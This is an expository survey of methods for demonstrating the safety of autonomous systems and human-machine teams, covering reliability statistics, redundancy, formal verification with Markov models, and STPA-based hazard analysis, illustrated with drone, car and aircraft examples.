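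The saving depends entirely on the initial 90% confidence. If the engineers start at 50%, the required distance rises to 300 million miles, slightly more than under the ordinary method. If they start at 95%, they need no driving, because they have already assumed the confidence that the driving was meant to establish. They could try to justify the 90% from past projects. Under a simple model in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper, a developer whose last *n* systems all met their targets can expect the next to do so with probability (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), so eight successes out of eight would support 90%. But the model assumes that the new system is similar to the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two software projects are.

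Early versions of the method were designed for equipment such as nuclear protection systems, where testers expect no failures. The 2019 paper extended it to systems that fail during testing, as AI systems do. Researchers have also examined the assumption that tests are independent, which is doubtful for, say, twenty drone flights on the same calm afternoon. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites studies from 2023 and 2024 on tests that may be correlated.

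*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a further development, *confidence bootstrapping*, in which a company starts with a small deployment and expands in stages. It uses conservative inference to calculate a lower bound on the chance of completing the next stage without failure, and expands as safe operation raises that bound. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an ignorant observer gives a rough illustration. After 10,000 flights without failure, the chance of another 500 is about 95%, so the company might fly those and recalculate. Each stage exposes few people, but the risks add up. By the same formula, the chance of getting from 10,000 flights to 20,000 without a failure is only one half, however many stages the company uses. Stronger prior evidence would improve those odds.

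### Near misses and simulated failures

A drone that passes within a metre of a wall has not failed, but analysts can estimate the frequency of collisions from such near misses alone. They do this with *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small observations.

The drone company could begin by choosing a margin, say 5 metres, and counting every flight that comes closer than that to an obstacle. For each one it records *y*, the distance by which the drone intruded into the margin. If the margin is small enough to pick out only extreme events, then for a wide range of underlying distributions the intrusions approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

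P(intrusion exceeds *y*) = (1 + ξ*y*/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The company estimates the scale σ and the shape ξ from its near misses, then extends the curve to *y* = 5 metres, where the drone hits the obstacle. Suppose 200 flights out of 10,000 come inside the margin and σ is 0.5 metres. If ξ is 0, the formula becomes exp(−*y*/σ) and the company can expect about one collision in 1.1 million flights. If ξ is 0.1, it can expect one in about 51,000. If ξ is −0.1, the curve reaches zero at the obstacle, so the estimated probability of a collision is zero. With 200 near misses the standard error of ξ is about 0.07, so the data can hardly distinguish these cases.

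The method also assumes that collisions are more severe versions of the recorded near misses. This is reasonable for a drone that drifts in the wind, but not for one whose camera cannot detect thin wires, because that drone may pass close to many wires without recording a near miss and then hit one.

Simulation allows engineers to produce rare conditions on purpose. Suppose a strong gust occurs on one landing in 10,000 and causes a crash one time in 50, so that gusts crash the drone on 2 landings in a million. A million ordinary simulated landings would contain about two such crashes, too few for a good estimate. With *importance sampling*, engineers simulate the gust much more often than it occurs and correct for this afterwards. If *p*(*x*) is the real frequency of conditions *x*, *q*(*x*) is their frequency in the simulator and *N* is the number of runs, then

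P(crash) ≈ (1/*N*) × sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all runs that crash

If half of 10,000 simulated landings include the gust, about 100 will crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated probability of a crash is 100 × 0.0002/10,000, or 2 in a million. Ordinary simulation would need 50 million runs to produce as many crashes.

This saving depends on knowing which conditions are dangerous and how often they occur. If gusts are really five times as common as the engineers think, their estimate is five times too low, and more runs will not reveal the error. The engineers may also overlook a second fault that crashes the drone on one calm landing in a million. That fault would raise the total risk by half, but 5,000 calm runs would almost certainly not trigger it. Importance sampling therefore makes up for insufficient data much better than for incomplete information.

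Running tests faster than real time also has limits. Butler and Finelli calculated that testers could demonstrate aviation-grade reliability in 16 days for a system that receives one input a month, if each test took a tenth of a second. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs a second, so testing it would still take about a million years. Computers have become much faster since then, and in 2011 Littlewood and Strigini accepted that very long simulated tests had become feasible. They expected the main limit to become doubts about the test equipment and about the program that judges whether each answer is correct.

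Better-chosen experiments can make each test-track run more informative. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, illustrate this with four factors that might affect how far away a sensor detects a stopped vehicle, including the vehicle's angle and the approaching car's speed. They first changed one factor at a time over 100 simulated trials. They then tested all 16 combinations of the factors' settings over 96 trials, which made the estimates about a third more precise and revealed an effect of angle, particularly at higher speeds, that the first design had missed. Because they had generated the data from a known equation, they could check that the second design's findings were correct.

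### Redundancy and the BMW example

Werling and colleagues developed their framework for BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They call reliance on road testing alone the "approval trap" and avoid it mainly through redundancy. If several sensors monitor the road, engineers can test each one to a modest standard and calculate how often too many will fail at the same time.

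In their simplified example, a camera, a lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and a radar look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of the three detect one. Over 1,000 representative encounters the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. The estimated chance of a miss is (misses + 1)/(encounters + 2), which avoids treating the perfect score as proof of perfection, so the three chances are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

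*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ ≈ 1.1 in 100,000

Engineers who tested only the car as a whole would need about 100,000 successful stops to reach the same estimate, so redundancy cuts the data needed by a factor of 100.

Rarer situations require even more driving to test. For example, a car encounters a vehicle stopped partly in its lane about once in 50 hours of driving. Werling and colleagues' illustrative risk limit allows the system to fail in only one in two million of these encounters. Demonstrating that directly would take about two million encounters, or 100 million hours of driving.

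The factor of 100 depends on the assumption that the sensors fail independently. Suppose that in one encounter in 10,000, heavy spray or another shared condition blinds two of them at once. The chance of missing the pedestrian rises to about 11 in 100,000, ten times the calculated figure. A test of 1,000 encounters has a 90% chance of containing no such case, so the engineers would probably never discover the problem. They would need about 270,000 encounters without a joint miss, more than in the whole-car test they were trying to avoid, to show directly with 95% confidence that two sensors miss together no more often than 1.1 times in 100,000.

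Failures can coincide even when the sensors share no parts and do not affect each other. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to variation in the difficulty of the task. If *D* is the chance that a given sensor misses in a given situation, and two sensors find the same situations difficult, then

P(both miss) = E[*D*²] = (E[*D*])² + Var(*D*)

Suppose two sensors each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000 overall, but all the misses happen in fog, which is present in 1% of encounters and makes each sensor miss 1 pedestrian in 10. Even if the sensors' misses are independent of each other within fog, both will miss the same pedestrian in 1 encounter in 10,000. That is 100 times the rate of 1 in a million expected if their misses were independent overall.

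Software written by separate teams has the same problem. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, considered three versions of a program that vote once a second, each with a one-in-a-million chance of error per vote. The chance that the system fails within an hour is about 1 in 100 million if the versions' errors are independent, but could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100 if they are not.

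Werling and colleagues address this problem by training each sensor's software on separate data and estimating its performance separately for each type of situation. They also model shared influences such as rain, which both shortens the distance at which sensors detect obstacles and lengthens the braking distance. They warn that radar and lidar can both have difficulty detecting stationary objects, which the car has to detect in a partly blocked lane, and that rare failures provide little data for estimating how strongly failures depend on each other. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for neural networks. Independent subsystems greatly reduce the amount of test data needed, but correlated ones reduce it less, and showing that the correlation is low requires additional data. The BMW approach is still better than treating the car as a black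 box, because engineers know which dependence to look for.

### When people are part of the system

Werling and colleagues describe driver assistance systems that rely on the driver for redundancy. Engineers limit how sharply a lane-keeping system can steer, so that the driver can probably correct any mistake it makes. One failure to keep the lane every 1,000 hours may then be acceptable, and about 3,000 failure-free hours on the road would demonstrate that rate.

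But the car and its driver together may have to meet a much stricter limit. If that limit is one uncorrected failure in a million hours and the car fails once every 1,000 hours, the driver can miss no more than 1 failure in 1,000. To demonstrate this, drivers would have to catch about 3,000 failures in a row, which would take about three million hours of driving. Testing the car and driver as a single unit would take just as long. Experimenters could provoke 3,000 failures in a simulator within weeks, but drivers who face a failure every few minutes are much more alert than drivers who have not seen one for months.

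People also differ, so the number of people in a trial matters as well as the number of flights. Suppose the drone company recruits 20 operators, who each complete 500 flights without a failure. If every operator had the same failure rate, the company could be 95% confident from those 10,000 flights that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. But a minority of operators may be unsafe in a way that 500 flights would certainly reveal. Finding none among 20 gives 95% confidence only that they make up no more than 14% of all operators. A million more flights by the same 20 people would not lower that limit, but recruiting 40 more operators would lower it to about 5% if they also had no failures.

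The exponential formula also assumes a constant failure rate, and people change with experience. If *r*(*t*) is the team's failure rate at time *t*, the chance of completing a trial of length *T* without failure is

P(no failure by *T*) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ *r*(*t*) d*t*)

A failure-free trial therefore bounds only the team's average failure rate during the trial. New operators may become more skilled, so early failures can make the team look worse than it will be. They may also come to rely on the drone too much, and a clean record may even encourage them to stop checking it. Suppose the drone makes a dangerous error on 1 flight in 10,000, and operators catch 90% of these errors in their first month but only half after six months. The team's failure rate rises from 1 in 100,000 flights to 5 in 100,000, even though the drone hasn't changed. The company could fly 300,000 flights without a failure in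 the first month and still underestimate the failure rate in the seventh.

Multiplying separate failure rates for the driver and the car would also leave out coordination failures. One example is conflicting decisions, which *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) traces to inconsistent understandings of the situation.

Software updates shorten the usable record further. On the strictest view, each update resets the count of safe flights to zero, because a bad repair can make a program worse by any amount. A company that flies 20,000 times a month and updates its software monthly could then never claim, at 95% confidence, a failure rate lower than 1.5 in 10,000. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* summarises recent extensions of conservative Bayesian inference that carry evidence across an update if engineers can justify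 believing that the update is an improvement. Suppose the company begins with 95% Bayesian confidence that its drones' failure rate is below the limit, and is 99% sure that any given update makes them no worse. It can claim at least 94% confidence after one update and, with no new evidence, at least 83% after twelve.

An improvement to the drone may make the team worse. If an update halves the drone's dangerous errors to 1 in 20,000 flights, but operators relax and catch 70% of them instead of 90%, the team's failure rate rises from 1 to 1.5 in 100,000 flights. BMW's engineers can record what the sensors received during a track test and run new software on the recording, so they don't need to repeat the test for every version. A recording of an operator is much less useful, because it cannot show what the operator would have done if the new software had displayed something different. After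 an update that changes what operators see or how often the drone needs their help, the company would need new trials with people, or a good reason to think operators will behave as before.

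## Proofs about models of the machine and its operator

A mathematical proof can cover everything a model of a human-autonomy team could do, including sequences of events too rare to turn up in any trial. Engineers call this approach *formal verification*. They describe the system in a precise language, state a property it should have, such as never taking off without enough charge to land, and use software to prove the property or find a counterexample. One common method, *model checking*, explores every state the model can reach. A drone with ten battery levels, five flight modes and an operator who is either watching or not has 100 possible states, which a computer can check in an instant. But each further yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible states, so engineers have to leave most details of the real world out of the model.

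A proof therefore shows only that a model has a property, provided that certain assumptions hold. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report, describes the usual pattern, in which a system guarantees some conditions on the assumption that others hold. For example, software might guarantee a safe landing if the wind stays below 12 metres a second, but not in a stronger gust. A proof also does not correct a bad specification, such as the one for the A320 that crashed at Warsaw.

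### Known odds and open choices

A model of a drone team has to include events that nobody can predict. If the company has good records of gusts, the model can give a gust a probability, such as 2% per landing. If nobody knows how often operators press "continue" instead of "land", the model can allow both buttons without giving either a probability. Verification researchers call such a choice *nondeterministic*. (Hou's "indeterministic conditions" are broader and include the gusts.) The proof must then hold whichever button the operator presses. This is safe but can be very pessimistic, because the worst operator the model allows may ignore every alarm.

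A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, can include both events with known probabilities and choices that have not been fixed. It has a set of states, the actions available in each state and, for each action, the probabilities of the states that may follow. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include any part of the past that matters. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a model from 2015 in which a drone patrols a road network while a person steers its camera. The operator's accuracy depends on skill, workload and fatigue, so the model keeps a count that represents fatigue. For simplicity, it sets workload to low or high with equal probability.

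A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. *Probabilistic model checking* calculates the highest or lowest probability, over all possible policies, of an event such as a crash. If the model leaves open what the operator or the weather will do, the highest probability of a crash is a worst-case guarantee. If it leaves open what the drone will do, the calculation also finds the drone's safest policy.

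An ordinary MDP assumes that the machine can tell which state it is in. In a *partially observable* MDP, it has only indirect evidence and has to work out how likely each state is. Suppose the drone's software puts the chance that the operator is paying attention at 80%. Attentive operators acknowledge a routine message 90% of the time and distracted ones 30%. If no acknowledgement arrives, the chance that the operator is attentive falls to

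(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 36%

The drone could then stop relying on the operator and land. This form suits incomplete information well but is much harder to analyse. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that no algorithm can find the best policy for every such problem with an unlimited time horizon.

A machine can succeed even when its information is wrong. Rakow (2022), in *A Doxastic Characterisation of Autonomous Decisive Systems*, gives the example of a car that must turn across the path of an oncoming vehicle. The turn is safe if the other vehicle is fast, because it will have passed, but not if it is slow. The car infers speed from colour, and its sensor confuses red with blue at a distance, so at first it expects a slow vehicle to be fast. But it has to drive forward one step before it can turn, and by then it is close enough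 to see the right colour. Rakow's method checks whether a machine could meet its goals despite such errors, however its surroundings behave within the model.

Often engineers know something about a probability, but not its exact value. *Robust Probabilistic Temporal Logics* (2023) points out that determining exact probabilities is often impossible and that verification results can be highly sensitive to them. An *interval* MDP replaces each exact probability with a range. Suilen and colleagues describe the analysis as a game in which the machine chooses an action and an opponent called "nature" then chooses the worst probabilities within the ranges. If V(*s*) is the guaranteed probability of finishing safely from state *s*, then

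V(*s*) = max over actions of [min over allowed probabilities *p* of Σ *p*(*s*′) V(*s*′)]

The program gives a safe landing the value 1 and a crash the value 0, then applies the formula repeatedly until the other values stop changing. To find the worst probabilities, it first gives every outcome its lower bound. It then adds the remaining probability to the worst outcome until that outcome's probability reaches its upper bound, then to the next worst, and so on. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) explains how PRISM, a widely used model checker, accepts such ranges and calculates the worst and best cases.

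### What better data on the operator would buy

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a hazard such as a failing battery arises on 1% of the company's flights. A monitor on the drone detects 90% of these hazards and alerts the operator, who responds in time with probability *r*. The company knows only that *r* is between 0.70 and 0.95. The chance that a flight has a hazard that nobody deals with is

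risk = 0.01 × (1 − 0.9*r*)

The risk is 0.145% if *r* is 0.95 and 0.37% if *r* is 0.70, so the proof can show only that the risk is no higher than 0.37%. If the company knew nothing about *r*, it would have to allow for an operator who never responds, and the proof could show only that the risk is no higher than 1%.

If operators had responded in time to 34 of 40 test alerts, the company would calculate a range of about 0.70 to 0.95 for *r*, at 95% confidence. If they responded at the same rate to 400 alerts, the range would narrow to about 0.81 to 0.88 and the guaranteed risk would fall to 0.27%. With only the 40 test alerts, a perfect monitor would reduce the guaranteed risk only to 0.30%, because *r* could still be as low as 0.70.

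The extra trials may show the company a safer way to fly, though they do not themselves make any flight safer. Suppose the drone can also respond to an alert by landing itself, which works between 76% and 80% of the time. After 40 trials, automatic landing has the better worst case, because the lower bound for the operator responding in time is only 70%. After 400 trials, that lower bound is 81%, which is above the 80% maximum for automatic landing. Switching from automatic landing to waiting for the operator then reduces the risk wherever the true values lie within their ranges.

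Whether a range includes zero also matters. Suppose the drone repeats its alert until somebody responds. If the chance of a response is at least 0.70 each time, whatever has happened before, five alerts in a row will fail at most 0.24% of the time, and somebody will eventually respond. If the chance could be zero, then in the worst case nobody ever responds. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) shows that faster methods designed for ordinary MDPs still work if every possible transition has a lower bound above zero. Otherwise some transitions could have zero probability, and the analysis needs methods designed for games against an opponent.

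Bahmani and colleagues also derive statistical guarantees for models whose ranges come from samples. If the company has 95% confidence in its range for *r*, it can have at most 95% confidence in the 0.37% figure based on the same trials, however rigorous the proof.

### A pilot and a learning co-pilot

NASA funded a group led by Collins Aerospace to verify a human pilot and a software co-pilot as a team. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) describes two scenarios for an air taxi flying over a city. In one, tall buildings make the GPS unreliable. The co-pilot finds that the GPS position disagrees with two other sensors, warns the pilot and recommends another sensor. The pilot makes the final decision. In the other, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad and the pilot has to choose another pad.

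The researchers described the team in AADL, a language for specifying the parts of a system and the connections between them. They used a tool called AGREE to give each part a contract stating what it assumes and what it guarantees. The pilot also had a contract, which included answering every warning about an unreliable sensor at the next time step. AGREE proved nine properties of the team from these contracts. One was that the team would use an unreliable sensor only if the pilot had disagreed with the warning, the sensor had just become unreliable, or no reliable sensor had been available one step earlier.

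This proof assumed that the co-pilot would satisfy its contract. The researchers had written the co-pilot's software in Soar, a system for building agents out of if-then rules. To check the assumption, they translated the software into the language of nuXmv, another model checker, and ran 50 queries. The whole process uncovered nine errors, five of them in the co-pilot's design. For example, the co-pilot could recommend a new sensor without checking that it was reliable. Two errors were in the translation, and a wrongly declared variable had made nuXmv "prove" properties that were false.

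The link between the two proofs was also imperfect. The contracts referred to a "recommended sensor", but the co-pilot's software had no such concept, so the researchers had to check the nearest equivalent. They also had to give nuXmv information about how the aircraft behaves. Without it, nuXmv produced counterexamples such as an aircraft that stayed on the ground at full throttle. Adding data from a flight simulator excluded this case, which was reasonable for their question. But an engine failure might also look like full throttle without a climb, so excluding the case could hide a real hazard.

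Bhattacharyya and colleagues put the pilot's "requirements" in quotation marks because engineers cannot impose requirements on a person as they can on software. They suggested testing these expectations in a simulator and using the display to enforce some of them, for example by disabling the "abort landing" button except during a landing.

In *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025) examined what happens if the pilot does not answer. Two requirements failed, the one that the pilot answers and the one about unreliable sensors. In the counterexample, the team kept using a sensor that the co-pilot had identified as unreliable, although a reliable one was available, because the pilot had neither agreed nor disagreed.

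In the simulations, the co-pilot could switch sensors by itself if the pilot did not answer within five seconds. This helps when the pilot is too busy to respond, but a pilot who needs ten seconds to disagree may find that the sensor has already changed. Engineers would need data on response times to choose a sensible limit.

The newer co-pilot also learns when a particular pilot wants a warning. It always warns about severe sensor errors, never warns about normal ones, and learns only whether to warn about the two levels in between. This is sensible because a badly learned preference cannot suppress the most important warnings. Ganeriwala and colleagues' AADL model includes the exchange of warnings and answers, but not how learning changes the co-pilot's behaviour.

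Neogi and colleagues had difficulty deciding when the learning should stop. They ran 50 trials and watched the scores that the software gave to warning and not warning, which settled at about 1.70 and −1.60 after about 35 trials. They call ending the training "more an art than a science" because the result was sensitive to the initial values and other stopping rules might have produced different warning thresholds.

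Stable scores show that the software's learned preference has stopped changing, but that preference may be wrong. The 35 trials also used a script in place of a pilot, and real pilots are less consistent. False alarms became less frequent when the software learned separate preferences for each type of error and phase of flight, but this requires more training. With three sensors, two levels of error and four phases of flight, it would have 24 preferences to learn. If each took 35 trials, that would be 840 trials for every pilot.

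### A driver with 13 states

The Collins group wrote the pilot's contract by hand. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, instead derived a model of a driver from simulated behaviour. Their simulated driver follows another car along a single-lane road. It is based on ACT-R, a psychological theory in the form of a computer program, which simulates perception, memory and action in cycles of about 50 milliseconds. The driver tries to keep a steady *headway*, which is the distance to the car in front divided by the driver's own speed:

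change in acceleration = *k*₁ × (change in headway) + *k*₂ × (headway − desired headway) × (time elapsed)

The ACT-R driver is too complex to verify directly, so the researchers used the L* algorithm to learn a simpler version. L* presents the simulated driver with sequences of headways, each at one of four levels, and records the acceleration the driver chooses and the mental steps that led to it. If the driver responds in the same way to everything tried after either of two sequences, L* treats both sequences as leading to the same state. It then compares its model with the ACT-R driver on random sequences and revises the model whenever they differ. The final model had 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each of the four headways in each state.

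The researchers next used UPPAAL, a model checker for systems in which timing matters, to design the automation. They set up a game in which the automation could accept the driver's acceleration, prompt the driver to look again, or brake. Its opponent controlled everything else, including the driver, the car in front and errors in the measured headway. UPPAAL found a strategy that kept the driver's car from hitting the car in front before reaching its destination, whatever the opponent did within the model. At one point in a simulation, the measured headway was zero and the driver chose to accelerate, so the automation braked.

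This method could help designers decide how much control a machine needs. If UPPAAL finds no winning strategy, they can give the automation more powerful actions or build a more detailed model of the driver. Proving a finished design correct would not show them these alternatives.

But "whatever the opponent did" covers only a limited range of human behaviour. The learned driver is deterministic, so it always responds in the same way to the same sequence of headways, and it never looks at a phone, for example. The random comparisons may also have missed rare responses by the ACT-R driver. Hajnorouzi and colleagues proposed testing the strategy against the full ACT-R driver and using any failures to improve the 13-state model, but had not yet applied this refinement. They also acknowledged that the method needs testing with real people.

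### Do the models fit real teams?

None of these papers reports a trial with real pilots or drivers, so the proofs may be correct and still give the wrong answer about a real team. Even established human models can fail when the job changes. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024) studied people supervising delivery drones for the company Wing and examined IMPRINT Pro, a tool for modelling workload. The tool adds the same workload for every extra drone, so supervising 20 is twice as much work as supervising 10. Earlier fieldwork had shown that this did not represent Wing's operation, and the study proposed a logarithmic relationship instead. In a simple version of that relationship, supervising 20 drones would be only about 30% more work than supervising 10. A proof based on the wrong relationship could give the wrong limit on the number of drones per operator.

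The model of the surroundings may also be wrong. Neogi and colleagues warn that a model-based safety analysis cannot be trusted if the model leaves out critical scenarios. In *A Continuous-Time Model of an Autonomous Aerial Vehicle* (2016), a detailed simulation of a search drone agreed with the bounds that PRISM had calculated from a much simpler model. This is good evidence that the simplification did little harm, but the two models would still have agreed if both had left out the same hazard. Farrell and colleagues describe a robot for removing space debris that appeared to meet its requirements in simulation, until physical tests revealed limitations of the hardware.

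Wide intervals can keep the proof valid even if the model of the person is somewhat wrong, but only if each interval covers the person's response rate in every situation that the model treats as the same. Suppose operators respond in time to 95% of alerts when they are busy but only 45% after a quiet hour, and 80% of the test alerts come when they are busy. The average is 85%, so 40 trials could easily produce the range from 0.70 to 0.95. But if real batteries tend to fail after a quiet hour, the risk is 0.595% per flight, well above the guaranteed maximum of 0.37%. The company could model busy and quiet periods as separate states, each with its own range, but it would first have to think of the distinction and then collect data on both.

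Another reply is to learn the model from human behavior. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes models that predict the next actions of people supervising uncrewed vehicles, including one that represents how long operators stay in each mental state. Such models can reveal patterns designers would not have thought of, but records of ordinary operation contain few emergencies to learn from. The L* algorithm avoids this problem by selecting which situations to test. This is easy with a simulated driver, which researchers can reset thousands of times, but harder with a real driver, who would remember the previous emergency and get tired of the experiment.

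Proofs and experiments can also correct each other. Farrell and colleagues describe a project in which a robot hands table legs to a person who is helping to assemble the table. The robot should let go only if the person's gaze, hand position and grip are right. The researchers combined formal verification, simulation and experiments with a physical robot, and used the results of each to improve the models or requirements of the others. This seems the most convincing way to model a person, though the evidence so far comes from a narrow task.

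Engineers can also check a proof's assumptions while the system is in use. The drone company's proof assumes that operators respond in time to at least 70% of alerts. If they responded in time to only 60 of the first 100, the company should doubt that assumption, because a result this low would occur only about 2% of the time if the true rate were 70%. If hazards occur on 1% of flights and the monitor detects 90% of them, collecting 100 genuine alerts would take about 11,000 flights.

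## Hazard analysis and simulation of the whole team

A proof about a drone and its operator covers only the events that engineers include in the model, so they first use hazard analysis to work out which events matter. The traditional approach is to list a system's components, ask how each could fail and trace the effects. This works well for a motor or a voltage sensor, but a team can have an accident even when no component fails.

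For example, the delivery company's planning software might calculate at 9:50, using the 8:00 wind forecast, that a drone has enough charge for its next trip. The operator has since received a warning of stronger winds, but the screen shows "battery sufficient" and the operator assumes this accounts for them. The drone leaves and runs out of charge over a housing estate. The battery, software and screen all worked as specified, and the operator followed the procedure. Analysts examining the components one by one would have asked what happens if the forecast stops arriving or the operator ignores a low-battery message, but neither happened here. The accident happened because the software and the operator had different information about the wind.

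Nancy Leveson, in the *STPA Handbook* (2018), attributes accidents like this to unsafe interactions between components, which can occur even when no component has failed. *Use of STPA for analyzing information flows in distributed autonomous systems* (2024), a set of slides on systems engineering, predicts that most accidents and mission failures will happen because a person or machine misinterprets information. Though only a prediction, this is a good reason to analyse the flow of information as carefully as the hardware.

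### From control structure to causal scenario

Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) treats safety as a control problem. A controller can be a person or a program, and an accident happens when the controllers together fail to keep the system out of a dangerous state.

Analysts begin by naming the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Neogi and colleagues define a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the surroundings are bad enough. Designers should also be able to do something about it. For instance, they can decide whether a high-voltage part is exposed, but not where people put their hands. For the delivery company, one loss is an injury to someone on the ground, and one hazard is a drone in the air without enough energy to reach a safe landing site.

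The analysts then draw the control structure, with the operator at the top, the fleet software below and the drones at the bottom. Downward arrows represent orders and upward arrows represent feedback. Each controller has a *process model*, which is its picture of what it controls. The wind problem may already be visible, because the new warning has an arrow to the operator but none to the planning software.

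Next, the analysts use STPA's four categories to ask when each order would be unsafe. The operator might not order a drone to land when its battery is failing, or might order it to land on a busy road. The order might come too late, after the drone has passed the last clear site. Or the operator might cancel the landing before the drone has touched down. For each unsafe control action, the analysts record the controller, the order and the circumstances that make it dangerous.

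Finally, the analysts look for scenarios that explain why a controller would act unsafely. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) describes fleet software that proposes plans for an operator to approve. The unsafe action is approving a plan too late, when it no longer meets the mission's objectives. In the paper's scenario, this happens because the software updates its plan so often that the operator never stops reviewing. If a review takes 40 seconds and a new plan arrives every 30, for example, even a diligent operator cannot finish reviewing one plan before the next replaces it. The remedy is a requirement on the software, such as a limit on how often it may revise a plan.

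### Unsafe combinations of actions

Standard STPA considers one controller's action at a time, so it can miss hazards when several controllers can do the same job. For example, if a drone can land by itself or on an operator's order, a failure by either to start the landing creates no danger as long as the other starts it. Analysts who look at each omission separately may accept both and never consider what happens when they occur together.

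Kopeikin and colleagues therefore extended the method to teams, and call the result STPA-Teaming. They identified nine "collaborative control dynamics", which are ways in which controllers depend on each other. All nine could occur in drone delivery:

| Dynamic | Example in drone delivery |
|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | The operator and the planning software need the same picture of the wind |
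| Lateral coordination | Two drones settle which of them will use a landing site first |
| Mutually closing control loops | The operator watches a camera at the landing site and tells the drone whether to keep descending |
| Shared authority | Either the drone or the operator can start a landing |
| Transfer of authority | The drone hands a difficult landing over to the operator |
| Dynamic authority | The software may change routes by itself, but only when the operator is busy |
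| Dynamic hierarchy | One drone directs the others if they lose contact with the fleet software |
| Dynamic membership | A second operator joins for the evening peak |
| Dynamic connectivity | A drone loses its link behind a tower block |

The analysts next list the possible combinations of actions. If the drone and the operator can each start a landing or a diversion to a charging station, each of these four actions is either started or not, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The analysts also consider timing, as there are eight ways in which one controller can start or end one action before the other controller starts or ends the other action. The number of combinations grows quickly. Four controllers with three possible actions each have 2¹² = 4,096 combinations, even without timing.

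Kopeikin and colleagues wrote an algorithm that keeps this manageable through abstraction. In the drone example, for instance, the analysts can first ask what the team as a whole does when a battery is failing, without asking who does it. In one of the 16 combinations nobody does anything, which is clearly dangerous. In six, the team starts only a landing or only a diversion, and if either would be safe, the analysts can set all six aside. In the other nine, the team starts both, so the analysts must work out what the drone would do with conflicting orders.

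*System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024), a doctoral thesis at MIT, applied the extended method to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes of hazards that an earlier analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but a second analysis of any system may reveal something new, particularly when the analyst invented the method. A fairer test would give separate groups of analysts the same system and the same amount of time, and have only some groups use the extension.

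Kopeikin and colleagues also used their framework to classify 101 interactions from the aerospace literature, in systems ranging from drone light shows to a ground station that assists an airliner's only pilot. On average, the systems not yet in service had more of the nine dynamics than those already in use. If this is generally true, we can learn little from the safety record of today's systems about the kinds of coordination that designers want to introduce next. But Kopeikin and colleagues point out that the sample does not represent all aerospace systems. Neogi and colleagues add that the MIT team came across most of the systems while reading about teaming, so one would expect them to find proposals for elaborate teamwork. Such systems are also much easier to propose than to get into service.

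### One recommendation, two decision loops

A narrower method starts from the messages that pass between a person and a machine. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) recommends examining these messages early in design, when changes are cheaper. It describes the person and the machine as each following a loop of four stages: observe, orient (make sense of the observations), decide and act. The two loops may run at very different speeds. Wherever an action in one loop produces something to observe in the other, the analysts ask how that interaction could go wrong.

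The example is an imaginary AI assistant for air traffic controllers, inspired by an incident in December 2023. An aircraft had declared a fuel emergency, and a busy controller missed a chance to land it earlier. In the example, the assistant recommends where to fit such an aircraft into the landing sequence, and the controller either accepts the recommendation or uses a different plan.

The analysts first draw both loops and mark each interaction, such as the controller reading the recommended sequence. They then ask general questions about the machine's output, including how often it is acceptable, whether the bad outputs follow a pattern, and whether the machine reports a confidence level. They also ask whether the same input always gives the same output, whether a small change in the input can greatly change the output, and how performance declines near the edge of the operational design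 domain. Separately, they ask whether the controller uses the output as the designer intended.

The analysts then turn the general answers into specific failures. Larwood and colleagues list three for this interaction. The recommended sequence may keep changing, the controller may be unable to understand it, or the controller may take too long to understand it. The first failure closely resembles the endless review of plans that Kopeikin and colleagues described.

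Finally, the analysts trace each failure forward to its effects and back to its causes. For example, an incomprehensible recommendation wastes the controller's time in an emergency. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may stop reading the recommendations (disuse) or accept them without understanding them (misuse). Larwood and colleagues find two possible causes: unusual data near the edge of the design domain, and a sequence that changes when the input changes slightly.

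The remedy depends on the cause. Designers could extend the domain to leave a safety margin, or have the assistant warn the controller near the domain's edge, though it may be hard to detect when the assistant is there. Managers could look for controllers who accept an unusually large or small share of recommendations. If the sequence changes constantly, designers might add *hysteresis*, which means changing an output only when the input has changed by more than a set amount. For example, the assistant could keep its current sequence until another one saves at least two minutes. This would make the display steadier, but it could delay a useful change when a second aircraft gets into trouble. The analysts would therefore need to analyse the interaction again with the new rule.

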